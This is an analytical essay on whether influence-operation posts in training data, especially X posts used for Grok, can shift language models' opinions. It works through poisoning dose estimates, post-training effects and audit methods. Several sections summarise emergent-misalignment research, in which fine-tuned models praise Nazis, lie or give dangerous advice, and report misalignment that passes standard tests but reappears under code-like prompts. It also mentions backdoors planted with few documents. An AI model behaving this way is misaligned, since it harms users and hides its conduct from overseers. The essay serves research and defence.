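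Only the row on removing text about AI involves text people had already published. It shows that ordinary writing can also shift a disposition, but the shift came from using a filter that flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

### Narrow lessons and broad misconduct

Emergent misalignment is a clear case of training on one behavior changing others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

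Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about subjects such as health, law or car maintenance. They looked for the cause with a tool that splits the model's internal activity into recognisable features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that rewarding one bad habit makes it act like a character who has other bad habits too.

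On this account, an operation's abusive posts could give a model more examples of unpleasant characters that later training might bring out. But the internet already contains plenty of these examples, and nobody has shown that a few more posts make such a character easier to bring out.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent and subliminal misalignment, tested the general idea with an artificial language instead of real text. It varied the share of pretraining data that showed a "misaligned" version of its tasks from 32.5% to 100%. For an easy task, the share made little difference to how widely misalignment later spread, but for a harder one, earlier exposure seemed to help it spread. Even the lowest share is far above what an operation could reach, and the researchers considered a natural-language version too expensive to run.

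The experiments on emergent misalignment don't resemble an influence operation much. Their bad examples are an assistant's replies to users, whereas social media posts are other people's remarks. The bad examples also make up a large part of the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues saw misalignment only when at least 25% of the health examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training earlier usually prevented it. Larger models were more prone to the effect, so results from the small models used in most pretraining experiments could understate the risk for a model the size of Grok.

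### What each stage of post-training changes

Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first stage of post-training, uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining. If the example answers to political questions are neutral, the model becomes more likely to answer such questions neutrally.

Preference training then uses pairs of answers, one marked as better. In the version based on reinforcement learning, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the assistant trains to maximise

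$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as fine-tuning left it, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far their output has diverged. The larger $\beta$ is, the more closely the assistant has to stick to the fine-tuned model. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains on the pairs themselves, but it also uses the fine-tuned model as its reference. A slant that survives fine-tuning is therefore part of the starting point that preference training protects, unless the preferred answers consistently go against it.

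Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these changes in *Value Drifts*. At many points during post-training, they gave models with 3 to 8 billion parameters a set of 550 questions on 11 subjects, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral.

Fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. That probability was close to its peak after only 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, made it more supportive of immigration instead. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, but 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

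Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of standard preference training as minimal, and most of the shifts they list are small, but on climate change two of the three methods raised support by 20 and 27 points. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers differ mainly in style, so they contain little information about values. When the researchers built pairs of answers that took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation moved the model's answers substantially, while the version with the penalty described above moved them on immigration by no more than two points.

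Large developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Rewarding correct code does not directly correct a political slant, but reinforcement learning can change dispositions that the reward does not measure. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for inaccurate answers in a single field, it became broadly misaligned. Neither Bhatia and colleagues nor Tice and colleagues tested reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, so its effect on a slant from pretraining is unknown.

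### Overwritten or covered over

Post-training may overwrite a slant, so that no prompt brings it out, or only suppress it. An assistant with a suppressed slant passes ordinary tests but can show the slant again under the right conditions.

Several results suggest that later training overwrites earlier shifts. In Graf and colleagues' largest model, at most about a fifth of the shift in opinion survived fine-tuning, and no measurable shift survived when the planted text had no speaker labels. In *Value Drifts*, fine-tuning needed few examples to change a model's stance. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to remove nearly all of the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, although it had nothing to do with code.

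But those tests gave the models no reminder of the slanted text. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding reminders of the training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code.

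The researchers also trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, which is closer to ordinary post-training. These models could also pass the standard tests but misbehave when the prompt looked like code. A prompt's subject can trigger misbehaviour too, not only its format. A model trained on poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but gave them 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

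Other work supports the same conclusion. When Wang and colleagues made only 5% of the fine-tuning data bad, the toxic-persona feature became more active while the misalignment score stayed at zero. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that mixing unrelated chats into bad training data did not eliminate misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on very fast recoveries. In its experiments, a few good examples also seemed to restore a model at once, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

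A more theoretical argument that post-training covers dispositions rather than removing them is that models are elastic. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) reports that it is easier to train a model back towards an earlier state than forwards to an aligned one, and that fine-tuning against the direction of post-training quickly returns the model towards what it learned in pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) attributes this to the pretraining data vastly outnumbering the examples used in alignment. Elasticity gives little reason to expect the influence of a coordinated operation to return, because the model moves back towards the pretraining text as a whole, and the operation wrote a tiny part of that text.

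*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the stances of training documents with those of the resulting models on eight policy issues. In OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, the stances leaned the same way from the base model through to the final assistant. But left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in both stages of training, by less than two to one in OLMo's pretraining sets and by more than four to one in the post-training sets. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the assistant kept its earlier stances or learned them again.

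The evidence for covering is strong when a model learned misconduct from fine-tuning data with at least 5% bad examples. For slant from pretraining, that evidence is only a reason to test more carefully. Retention should have at least two values, one for ordinary questions and one for prompts that resemble the original posts. For unlabelled text, retention on ordinary questions may be near zero in larger models, and nobody has measured it on prompts that resemble the posts. The difference could matter especially for Grok, because it answers people inside threads on X, where its prompt contains the same kind of text as an operation's posts.

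### Subjects that post-training leaves alone

Post-training examples can't cover every subject. A local power line or a minor politician in a small country may not appear in them. Ceron and colleagues classified about 2.5% of documents in OLMo's post-training data as politically left- or right-leaning, compared with an average of 5.4% in four pretraining sets.

It is unclear whether slant survives better on subjects that post-training barely covers. Tice and colleagues used post-training data that dealt mainly with harmful requests and toxic language but tested for deception and power-seeking, and a substantial part of most shifts remained. Graf and colleagues fine-tuned on general chat and safety examples, which presumably included little about Boeing and Airbus, yet most of the preference disappeared. The two experiments also differed in dose, model size and test format. A general habit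 of neutrality could explain why a slant fades on a subject the training examples don't cover. Models trained on WildChat became more neutral across many subjects, but the data included examples on those subjects.

The effect seems more likely to survive post-training in smaller languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media account for up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. If a developer writes most of its examples of balanced answers in English, the model has to learn from them to give balanced answers in a language where much of its pretraining text came from one side. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English, which is consistent with balance carrying over incompletely between languages but has other possible causes.

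### Platform data in later updates

Recent posts are an obvious source of text for updating models, and an operation's share of an update can be much larger than its share of the original training set. Three months of heavy posting would be a very small part of a ten-year archive, but if an update used only those three months, the operation's share of the update would equal its share of all posts from that period.

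Coordinated posts would also have more influence if they came late in training. In Tice and colleagues' base models, a tenth as many documents had a larger effect when they came late. SpacexAI has not said whether the further training that turned Grok 4.5 into Grok 4.6 used recent posts from X.

Whether a slant survives depends heavily on what the developer does next. A developer who updates the base model and then runs full post-training has another chance to remove the slant. Further training of a finished assistant, however, can weaken its existing post-training. In Xing and colleagues' experiment, even training on posts that GPT-4o-mini had rated as high quality raised Llama's risk of following harmful instructions from 61.4 to 83.8.

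Further training only partly repaired that kind of damage. Xing and colleagues trained the junk-trained model on up to 50,000 Alpaca instruction examples, containing 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. For the best repaired models, the gap with the original narrowed from 20 to 17.3 points on science questions, from 22.9 to 9 on long texts and from 27.4 to 17.4 on harmful instructions. Alpaca is a basic dataset, though, and a large developer's post-training would probably repair more.

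### Which links researchers have tested

No published experiment appears to have trained a model on posts from a real influence operation and then measured its opinions or dispositions. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) fine-tuned a model on tweets from such campaigns, but only to classify whether other tweets belonged to a campaign. Waight and colleagues' training on government-scripted news is the closest test that uses real propaganda.

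| Link | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Planted text in pretraining shifts opinions | Tested in models with up to 7 billion parameters |
| Text about AI shifts how a model behaves as an AI | Tested with synthetic documents, at about 1% of tokens or concentrated late in training |
| Posts from X shift dispositions | Tested only as further training on nothing but posts |
| An operation's posts shift dispositions | Inferred |
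| Post-training shrinks a shift from pretraining | Tested for supervised and preference training, with one reversal; unknown for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks |
| A hidden shift returns when the prompt resembles the training text | Tested for fine-tuning; inferred for pretraining |
| Repeated updates add to an operation's effect | Inferred |

The missing experiment is feasible because the tweets are available. The Internet Research Agency's part of Ferrara's collection has 8.8 million tweets, or about 300 million tokens at 35 tokens each. That is about 0.3% of a 100-billion-token training set, the size Zhang and colleagues used. One model could train on data that includes these tweets, and a second on data that includes the same number of ordinary tweets from the same years and in the same languages. Comparing the two would separate the effect of the operation from the effect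 of training on tweets in general. Both models would then need full post-training, followed by tests using prompts that look like the tweets and prompts that don't.

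## A worked estimate for a model trained on X

Take an operation of 10,000 accounts that each post 50 times a day for a year. Together they write 500,000 posts a day, or 182.5 million in the year. That is about 125 times the Internet Research Agency's average output, and close to the 212 million posts a year that King and colleagues attributed to Chinese government workers on commercial sites. It is therefore a very large operation. The other inputs are mostly assumptions too:

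| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 10,000 | Assumed |
| Posts per account | 50 a day for a year | Assumed |
| Posts on X | 350 million a day | SpaceX's filing |
| X's share of training tokens ($s$) | 5% | Assumed |
| Survival relative to ordinary posts ($k$) | 1, then 0.5 | Assumed; the earlier estimate for varied wording was 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Date of the posts used in training | All from the operation's year | Assumed |
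| Length of the operation's posts | Same as ordinary posts | Assumed |
| Content | Every post makes one claim, in varied words | Assumed |

The 5% is the weakest input. SpacexAI names X posts as a source without giving their share, and the guess is somewhat above the 3% or so that Reddit supplied to one open dataset. The dose is then

$$v = \frac{10{,}000 \times 50}{350{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.143\%$$

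$$d = v \times s \times k = 0.143\% \times 5\% \times 1 \approx 0.0071\%$$

If the operation's posts survive filtering half as often as ordinary ones, the dose falls from 0.0071% to about 0.0036%. In a training set of 20 trillion tokens, 0.0071% is 1.4 billion tokens, or 41 million posts.

The dose could be larger because the 350 million daily posts include reposts. If the proportions that Social Media Today gives for 2023 still hold, and the operation writes only new posts, it produces 0.36% of the new text on X and the dose is 0.018%. The dose would be smaller if the training data included older posts. SpacexAI's web crawler collected pages from January 2024 to June 2026, and if the X posts cover the same two and a half years, the dose from a one-year operation is 0.0029%.

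### From dose to shift

Both main estimates, 0.0071% and 0.0036%, lie between the two lowest doses that Graf and colleagues tested. Those doses, 0.001% and 0.01%, moved their largest base model by 11.2 and 18.7 points. A straight line between the two results, with the dose on a logarithmic scale, gives

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} \approx 11.2 + 7.5 \times \log_{10}\!\left(\frac{d}{0.001\%}\right)$$

This is 17.6 points for a dose of 0.0071% and 15.3 points for 0.0036%.

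Fine-tuning would remove most of that effect. After fine-tuning, planted text labelled as a chat still produced shifts of 2.3 and 3.3 points at the two doses tested, while unlabelled text produced none, even at 14 times the dose estimated here. A reasonable range for the shift in the finished assistant is therefore zero to about 3 points. A 3-point shift would mean that a model that would have favoured Boeing in 51 of 100 comparisons favours it in 54.

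### Changing one assumption at a time

The table shows the dose for each claim and the resulting shift in a base model like Graf and colleagues' largest. Nobody has measured the response to doses below 0.001%, so the table gives two numbers for those doses. The lower number assumes that the shift is proportional to the dose, and the higher one continues the line above.

| Assumption changed | Dose per claim | Shift in base model (points) |
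|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0071% | 18 |
| X supplies 1% of training tokens | 0.0014% | 12 |
| X supplies 20% | 0.029% | 19 |
| 1,000 accounts | 0.00071% | 8 to 10 |
| 100,000 accounts | 0.071% | 19 |
| Posts survive half as often as ordinary ones | 0.0036% | 15 |
| Operation posts each message 50 times in identical form ($k$ = 0.02) | 0.00014% | 2 to 5 |
| Operation divides its posts among fifty claims | 0.00014% | 2 to 5 |
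| 4,000 posts a day, like the Internet Research Agency | 0.000057% | 1 to 2 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 accounts raises the shift by only about one point, because the response is almost flat above 0.01%. Dividing the same posts among fifty claims reduces the shift in each by roughly 70% to 90%. The main estimate is high because it assumes a single claim, while real operations usually divide their effort, as the Internet Research Agency did.

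For the finished assistant, however, post-training matters more than the number of accounts, X's share of the tokens or the number of claims. It reduces an 18-point shift to 3 points or less.

All these figures also assume that the planted text's share of the training set determines the shift. Graf and colleagues' results partly suggest that the number of planted tokens determines it instead. Their largest model shifted by about 19 points at both the middle dose, about 5 million planted tokens, and the highest, about 52 million. Even an operation that divides its posts among fifty claims would supply about 29 million tokens for each claim in a 20-trillion-token training set. So if the number of tokens determines the shift, every row of the table, including the last, gives about 19 points. Finding out what the shift depends on is therefore more important than measuring any one input more precisely.

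### The same operation on a single topic

A third possibility is that the shift depends on the operation's share of the text about its subject. If all 500,000 daily posts concern a subject that attracts 350,000 genuine posts a day, the operation writes 59% of the posts about it on X. On a subject with 35 million genuine posts a day, a tenth of all posts on the platform, it writes 1.4%.

X is only one source of training text, and newspapers, forums and encyclopedias may cover the subject too. If $g$ is the share of all training tokens that are genuine text on the subject, the operation's share of the topic in the training set is

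$$t = \frac{d}{d+g}.$$

The last column of the table assumes that the rest of the training text discusses the subject as often as X does:

| Genuine posts a day on the subject | Operation's share of posts on X | Operation's share of all training text on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 350,000 | 59% | 6.7% |
| 3.5 million | 12.5% | 0.7% |
| 35 million | 1.4% | 0.07% |

The two columns differ widely, and the true figure depends on the subject. It could be near 59% for a quarrel that takes place almost entirely on X, such as one over a new power line. It would be closer to 6.7% for a subject with as many posts but extensive newspaper coverage.

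If the model reproduces the balance of opinion in its training text, and genuine opinion is evenly split, its leaning moves by half the operation's share of the text on a topic. For the smallest topic, that is 29 percentage points if people discuss it only on X and 3 points if they discuss it everywhere. For the largest, it is less than one point in both cases, although the overall dose is the same.

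### Why topic share may predict the shift better

Topic share probably matters because language models are trained to predict the next token. The model minimises its average error by giving each continuation of "the new data centre will make our electricity bills" a probability equal to how often it follows those words in the training text. A thousand posts by neighbours who say their bills stayed the same would change those frequencies, but a billion extra tokens of recipes would not.

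This would also explain why overall dilution has mattered so little in some experiments. Souly and colleagues varied the poisoned text's share from 0.1% to 5% in tests of their language-switching backdoor, and only the number of poisoned examples mattered. But no genuine text contained the trigger, so poisoned text always made up 100% of that "topic".

The best measurements of a response to topic share come from Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and continued their pretraining on statements about 52 well-established facts. One fact was that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and its false version named the tiger. Each statement appeared in several styles, including social media posts and news. The researchers varied what proportion of the statements was false, then checked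 which answers the models gave:

| False share of the statements | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

(The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but the detailed results reach that level only at 90%.)

If the table's figures apply directly, an operation that wrote 59% of the text on a topic would change about a third of the answers, and one that wrote 6.7% would change a few per cent at most. Some of the false answers at 10% may be mistakes that the models would have made anyway. The models held the correct answer through many checkpoints and then switched abruptly, so a check shortly before a switch could find nothing wrong.

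*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), a study of why models give false answers, supports the same idea with a smaller test. The test used 4,000 training sentences about people, always 40 per person, and varied only how often each of two competing candidates appeared with a particular fact. The candidates' relative frequency changed which one the models later preferred.

Neither experiment can separate the effect of topic share from that of overall dose, because each continued training only on text about its chosen subjects. When half of the statements in Churina and colleagues' training text were false, false statements made up half of both the text on the topic and the whole training set. Graf and colleagues varied the dose a hundredfold, but the planted text probably made up nearly all the text on its comparisons each time, so its topic share would have barely changed.

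### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would vary the two shares independently. Researchers could use Graf and colleagues' set-up with two little-known companies, so that they control nearly all the text comparing the two. One model would train on planted text at a dose of 0.01% and an equal amount of balanced text comparing the companies, for a topic share of 50%. A second would get a tenth as much of both, which lowers the dose tenfold but keeps the topic share at 50%. A third would get the same dose of planted text as the first but 19 times as much balanced text as planted text, which lowers the topic share to 5%.

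If topic share determines the shift, cutting both kinds of text to a tenth will make little difference, while adding balanced text will greatly reduce the shift. If the dose determines it, the results will be reversed.

A fourth model could test whether the planted tokens' share of the training data matters separately from their number. It would train on ten times as much ordinary text as the first model, with the same number of planted and balanced tokens. A smaller shift than the first model's would mean that the share does matter.

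The experiment is feasible. Graf and colleagues report that pretraining their largest model took about nine hours on four nodes of H100 processors, so the first three runs would take little more than a day if done one after another, and the fourth would take about four days. The researchers would need to repeat each run with different random seeds. They would also have to fine-tune and retest every model, because a difference between base models might not survive post-training.

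### Estimates that reach a different answer

Several published results suggest larger or smaller effects than the estimate here. Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning*, replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a widely used dataset, with medical misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* quotes the researchers' figures for vaccines, where one million of 100 billion tokens, taken from 2,000 generated articles, increased harmful content by 4.8%. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes this as the increase in harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts.

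Graf and colleagues found a shift of 11.2 points at the same dose, but the two numbers measure different things. A model can rank one sentence slightly above another without ever writing it, so the same change in a model will usually look smaller when researchers count harmful text. There is also a great deal of genuine text about vaccines, so the medical result is useful evidence that a dose below 0.0071% can have some effect even on a widely discussed subject.

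*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) reports a much larger effect, using real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. In fact, 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and police had charged 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 100 such passages mixed with neutral text, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

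The model said the arson arrests had happened in 15 of 36 answers. It did so in 1 of 36 after training on neutral text alone, and in 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Ten of the twelve prompts never mentioned arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 assertions. The number of assertions ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 answers across the three training runs.

The planted passages totaled only about 4,500 tokens, about as many as in 130 posts on X. But they made up 1.76% of the training text, nearly 250 times the share in the worked estimate, and they came at the very end of training. The experiment resembles updating an existing model more than pretraining one from scratch. Waight and colleagues got a strong effect from further training on scripted news for similar reasons.

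Updates could matter for Grok, because SpacexAI says it continuously refines the model on new data, though it doesn't say whether that data includes posts from X. If half the text in an update came from X and the operation was active throughout the period, the operation's dose in the update would be 0.07%, ten times the main estimate.

An opinion has to compete with genuine text, unlike a backdoor's trigger. The experiments that planted a backdoor with only 250 documents therefore don't show that the operation would have an enormous effect, even though its 1.4 billion tokens are about 3,400 times as many as those documents contained.

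### Extrapolating from small models

Grok 4.5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, at least 190 times as many as Graf and colleagues' largest model. A curve measured on that model may have a different shape for Grok 4.5, in which case no simple correction for size would work.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found this problem with a different kind of harm. They corrupted part of the training text at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The harm approximately followed

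$$\Delta(\epsilon) \approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share of the text. Both $C$ and $a$ changed with model size and with how long training continued. The exponent matters most when extrapolating. Cutting the corrupted share tenfold reduces the harm tenfold if $a$ is 1, but only about threefold if $a$ is 0.5.

Halder and colleagues also prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, a small amount of corrupted text moves a model's parameters in proportion to its share. If the same held for the model's opinions at doses too small for anyone to have tested, the lower figures in the sensitivity table would be the better ones. However, under the same conditions their theory predicts that the loss in text quality grows with the square of the corrupted share, and the exponents in their training runs were not whole numbers. They conclude that the smooth theory doesn't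 describe real pretraining well, so it only weakly supports the lower figures.

Graf and colleagues' experiment is also limited by its choice of claims. Few people have strong views on whether Citroën is better than Renault, and developers don't train their assistants to be careful about it. On a political subject, the model has usually read many opposing arguments, and post-training may address the question directly. These are both reasons to expect an ordinary political opinion to shift less than a preference between car makers.

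What a shift in the preference score means for a user is also uncertain. Tian and Rizoiu tested this by training eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and then using them in a game. The models answered yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. The models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time in direct comparisons, but the false training raised the rate at which the rule picked it in the game by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

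Model size could change that result even when the direct score barely changed. Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters all scored between 97% and 100% in the direct comparisons, but their increases in the game were 14.4, 4.0 and 3.1 points, respectively. A 9-billion-parameter model from another family moved by 10.3 points, so size was not the only influence.

The direct score can also miss an effect. In a version with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a correct choice became the false capital. So even if the preference score shifts by only zero to 3 points, the model's summaries or recommendations could change by more.

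No comparable estimate is possible for dispositions such as honesty or hostility, because nobody has measured how they respond to a range of small doses in pretraining. Tice and colleagues spread documents about badly behaved AI systems throughout training, but the documents' share of the tokens was about 140 times the dose estimated here, and post-training reversed their effect.

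## Checking whether a deployed model has been influenced

If a chatbot falsely says that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, bought a hotel and casino in Cyprus with stolen Western aid, the answer alone doesn't show where the chatbot got the story. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, links this story to Storm-1516, a Russian operation, and reports that several chatbots have repeated such stories as fact.

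### Four causes of the same answer

A model that repeats an influence operation's story may have trained on the operation's text. It may instead have searched the web while answering and summarised a propaganda site, in which case its weights need not contain the story. The developer's instructions or post-training could also be responsible, for example if they taught the model to distrust mainstream newspapers. Or the cause may be a data void, a subject with few or no reliable sources. If only propaganda sites have written about the subject, even a model with no slant of its own may repeat their version.

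These causes can overlap, because a data void can affect a model through its training text or its search results. A void can also exist for chatbots but not for people when news sites block AI systems from retrieving their articles. FDD (2026), an American think tank, cites a finding by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites do this.

Several tests can help separate the causes:

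| Test | Result that points to training data | Result that points elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Switch web search off | The slant remains | It disappears: search |
| Remove the developer's instructions | The slant remains | It disappears: instructions |
| Test the base model | The base model has the same slant | Only the assistant has it: post-training |
| Compare versions trained before and after the operation began | The slant grows on the operation's claims only | It grows on similar claims too: a general change in the model |
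| Give the model the start of the operation's texts | It completes them word for word | It fails: inconclusive |
| Ask in several languages with search off | The slant is strongest in the operation's language | It varies only with search on: search results |
| Compare well-covered and poorly covered subjects | The slant appears on both | It appears only on poorly covered ones: a data void |

No single row proves that an operation caused the slant. A base model can also pick up a slant from genuine writers, and an operation's text would have the most effect where there is little other text.

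### Running the tests

Switching search off is the easiest test and should come first. Reading the links under an answer is a poor substitute, because a model can search without citing what it finds. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 had two ways of searching the web and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to work out its sources from the text of its answers. They also asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian town of Volnoye. Its answers ranged from finding no evidence of this to stating it as fact, so asking only once could have given either result.

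Outsiders often can't test the base model, because most companies release only the finished assistant. Those with access to the base model can score it by comparing the probabilities it gives to two opposite answers, as Graf and colleagues did.

To compare versions, a tester needs two sets of questions: some about claims the operation made, and some about similar claims it didn't make. If $T$ is the rate of slanted answers on the operation's claims and $C$ is the rate on the others, the estimated effect is

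$$E = (T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}}).$$

If $T$ rises from 20% to 29% and $C$ rises from 20% to 27%, only 2 points of the 9-point rise in $T$ are specific to the operation's claims.

Without the second set, ordinary product changes can be mistaken for the effects of propaganda. In audits of chatbots by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, the share of false answers rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. But according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the chatbots had also added web search, and by 2025 they answered every prompt instead of declining some.

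The comparison can also hide an effect, because fact-checkers publish corrections in response to influence operations. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, which found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once the model trains on them. A newer model may therefore have trained on more corrections as well as more propaganda.

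Asking a model to complete a passage can show that it trained on the document, as DFRLab found with an RT article. This works poorly for an operation that words every post differently, because models mostly memorise repeated text. Testing for an invented detail may work better. In January 2025 Russian state media reported the death of Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 instructor who did not exist. A model that connects his name with F-16s when search is off has probably trained on some version of the story. But that version could be a debunking, so the tester also has to ask the model whether Hansen was real.

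Comparing a chatbot's answers across languages is easy, but the results are hard to interpret while search is on. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false pro-China claims. When asked ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Eight did worse in Mandarin, but ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English. Stock phrases from Chinese officials, such as "Taiwan is an inalienable part of China", appeared in 18% of the Mandarin answers and 7% of the English ones.

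Lin and Blachez attribute the gap to the sources available in each language, and some answers cited Chinese state media directly. Waight and colleagues found a similar gap when they audited commercial models, and connected it to training data. Both explanations could be right, and repeating the NewsGuard test without search would show how much each contributes. The gap can also be small. ISD, a British think tank, found Russian sources in 12 of 60 results each for Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each for German and French.

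A tester can check for a data void by asking about events that differ mainly in how much reliable coverage they received. When NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the Bucha massacre, which journalists covered extensively, all except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. DeepSeek repeated China's official position. Asking about newly invented false claims would also help. A chatbot that accepts those as readily as the operation's claims is probably just inclined to agree with the user.

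Even a well-designed test needs a lot of questions to detect a small shift. The worked estimate for a large operation on X gave a shift of zero to 3 points in the finished assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two versions that each favour one side about half the time, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.03^2} \approx 4{,}400$$

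independent questions per version. Asking both versions the same questions can reduce that number, but most audits of chatbots and propaganda have used a few dozen prompts or fewer. They can find gross failures, but not a shift of this size.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known claim that propaganda has influenced chatbots concerns the Pravda network of pro-Kremlin websites. NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) reported a rate of only 5% in a separate test, and attributed the repetition to data voids rather than deliberate "grooming" of models.

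| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok-2 |
| Material | 15 false narratives | 13 prompts |
| Answers | 450, judging by the percentages | 416 |
| Scoring | False claim repeated, claim debunked, or no answer | False claim supported or not |
| False claims repeated or supported | 33.5% | 5% |
| Answers that debunked the claim | 48.2% | Not counted separately |
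| No answer or inconclusive | 18.2% | Counted as not supporting |

The prompts explain part of the difference. NewsGuard normally asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as someone who already believes it, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* (Shumlianskyi, 2025) reports 15 narratives, and three prompts on each would give the 450 answers that fit the published percentages. A third of the prompts would then have been malicious. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends such prompts on the grounds that some real users have agendas too. That is a fair reason to include them, but the combined rate then doesn't describe what an ordinary user would see. Malicious prompts probably don't explain the whole result, because Lin and Blachez left them out of their 2026 percentages and still found false claims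 in 24% of English answers.

The wording of questions also made a difference in ISD's research. Chatbots referred to Russian sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for biased questions and 24% for manipulative ones, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*.

Alyukov and colleagues used 13 prompts. They adapted five from NewsGuard's report, three covered false claims that major media had widely debunked, and five covered obscure details found in Pravda stories. They entered each prompt into each chatbot eight times, four times in Manchester and four in Bern. Repeating the prompts was a good way to measure randomness, but it makes the sample look larger than it is. For three of the four chatbots, repeated answers to the same prompt agreed at least 96% of the time on whether they supported the false claim, so the result depends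 on little more than 13 prompts and four chatbots.

The rate also varied by product. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, compared with 3.8% for Copilot and for Grok-2 in Switzerland. Copilot gave nearly all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, and these made up close to a third of its 104 answers. Only four of the 34 used the links to support a false claim.

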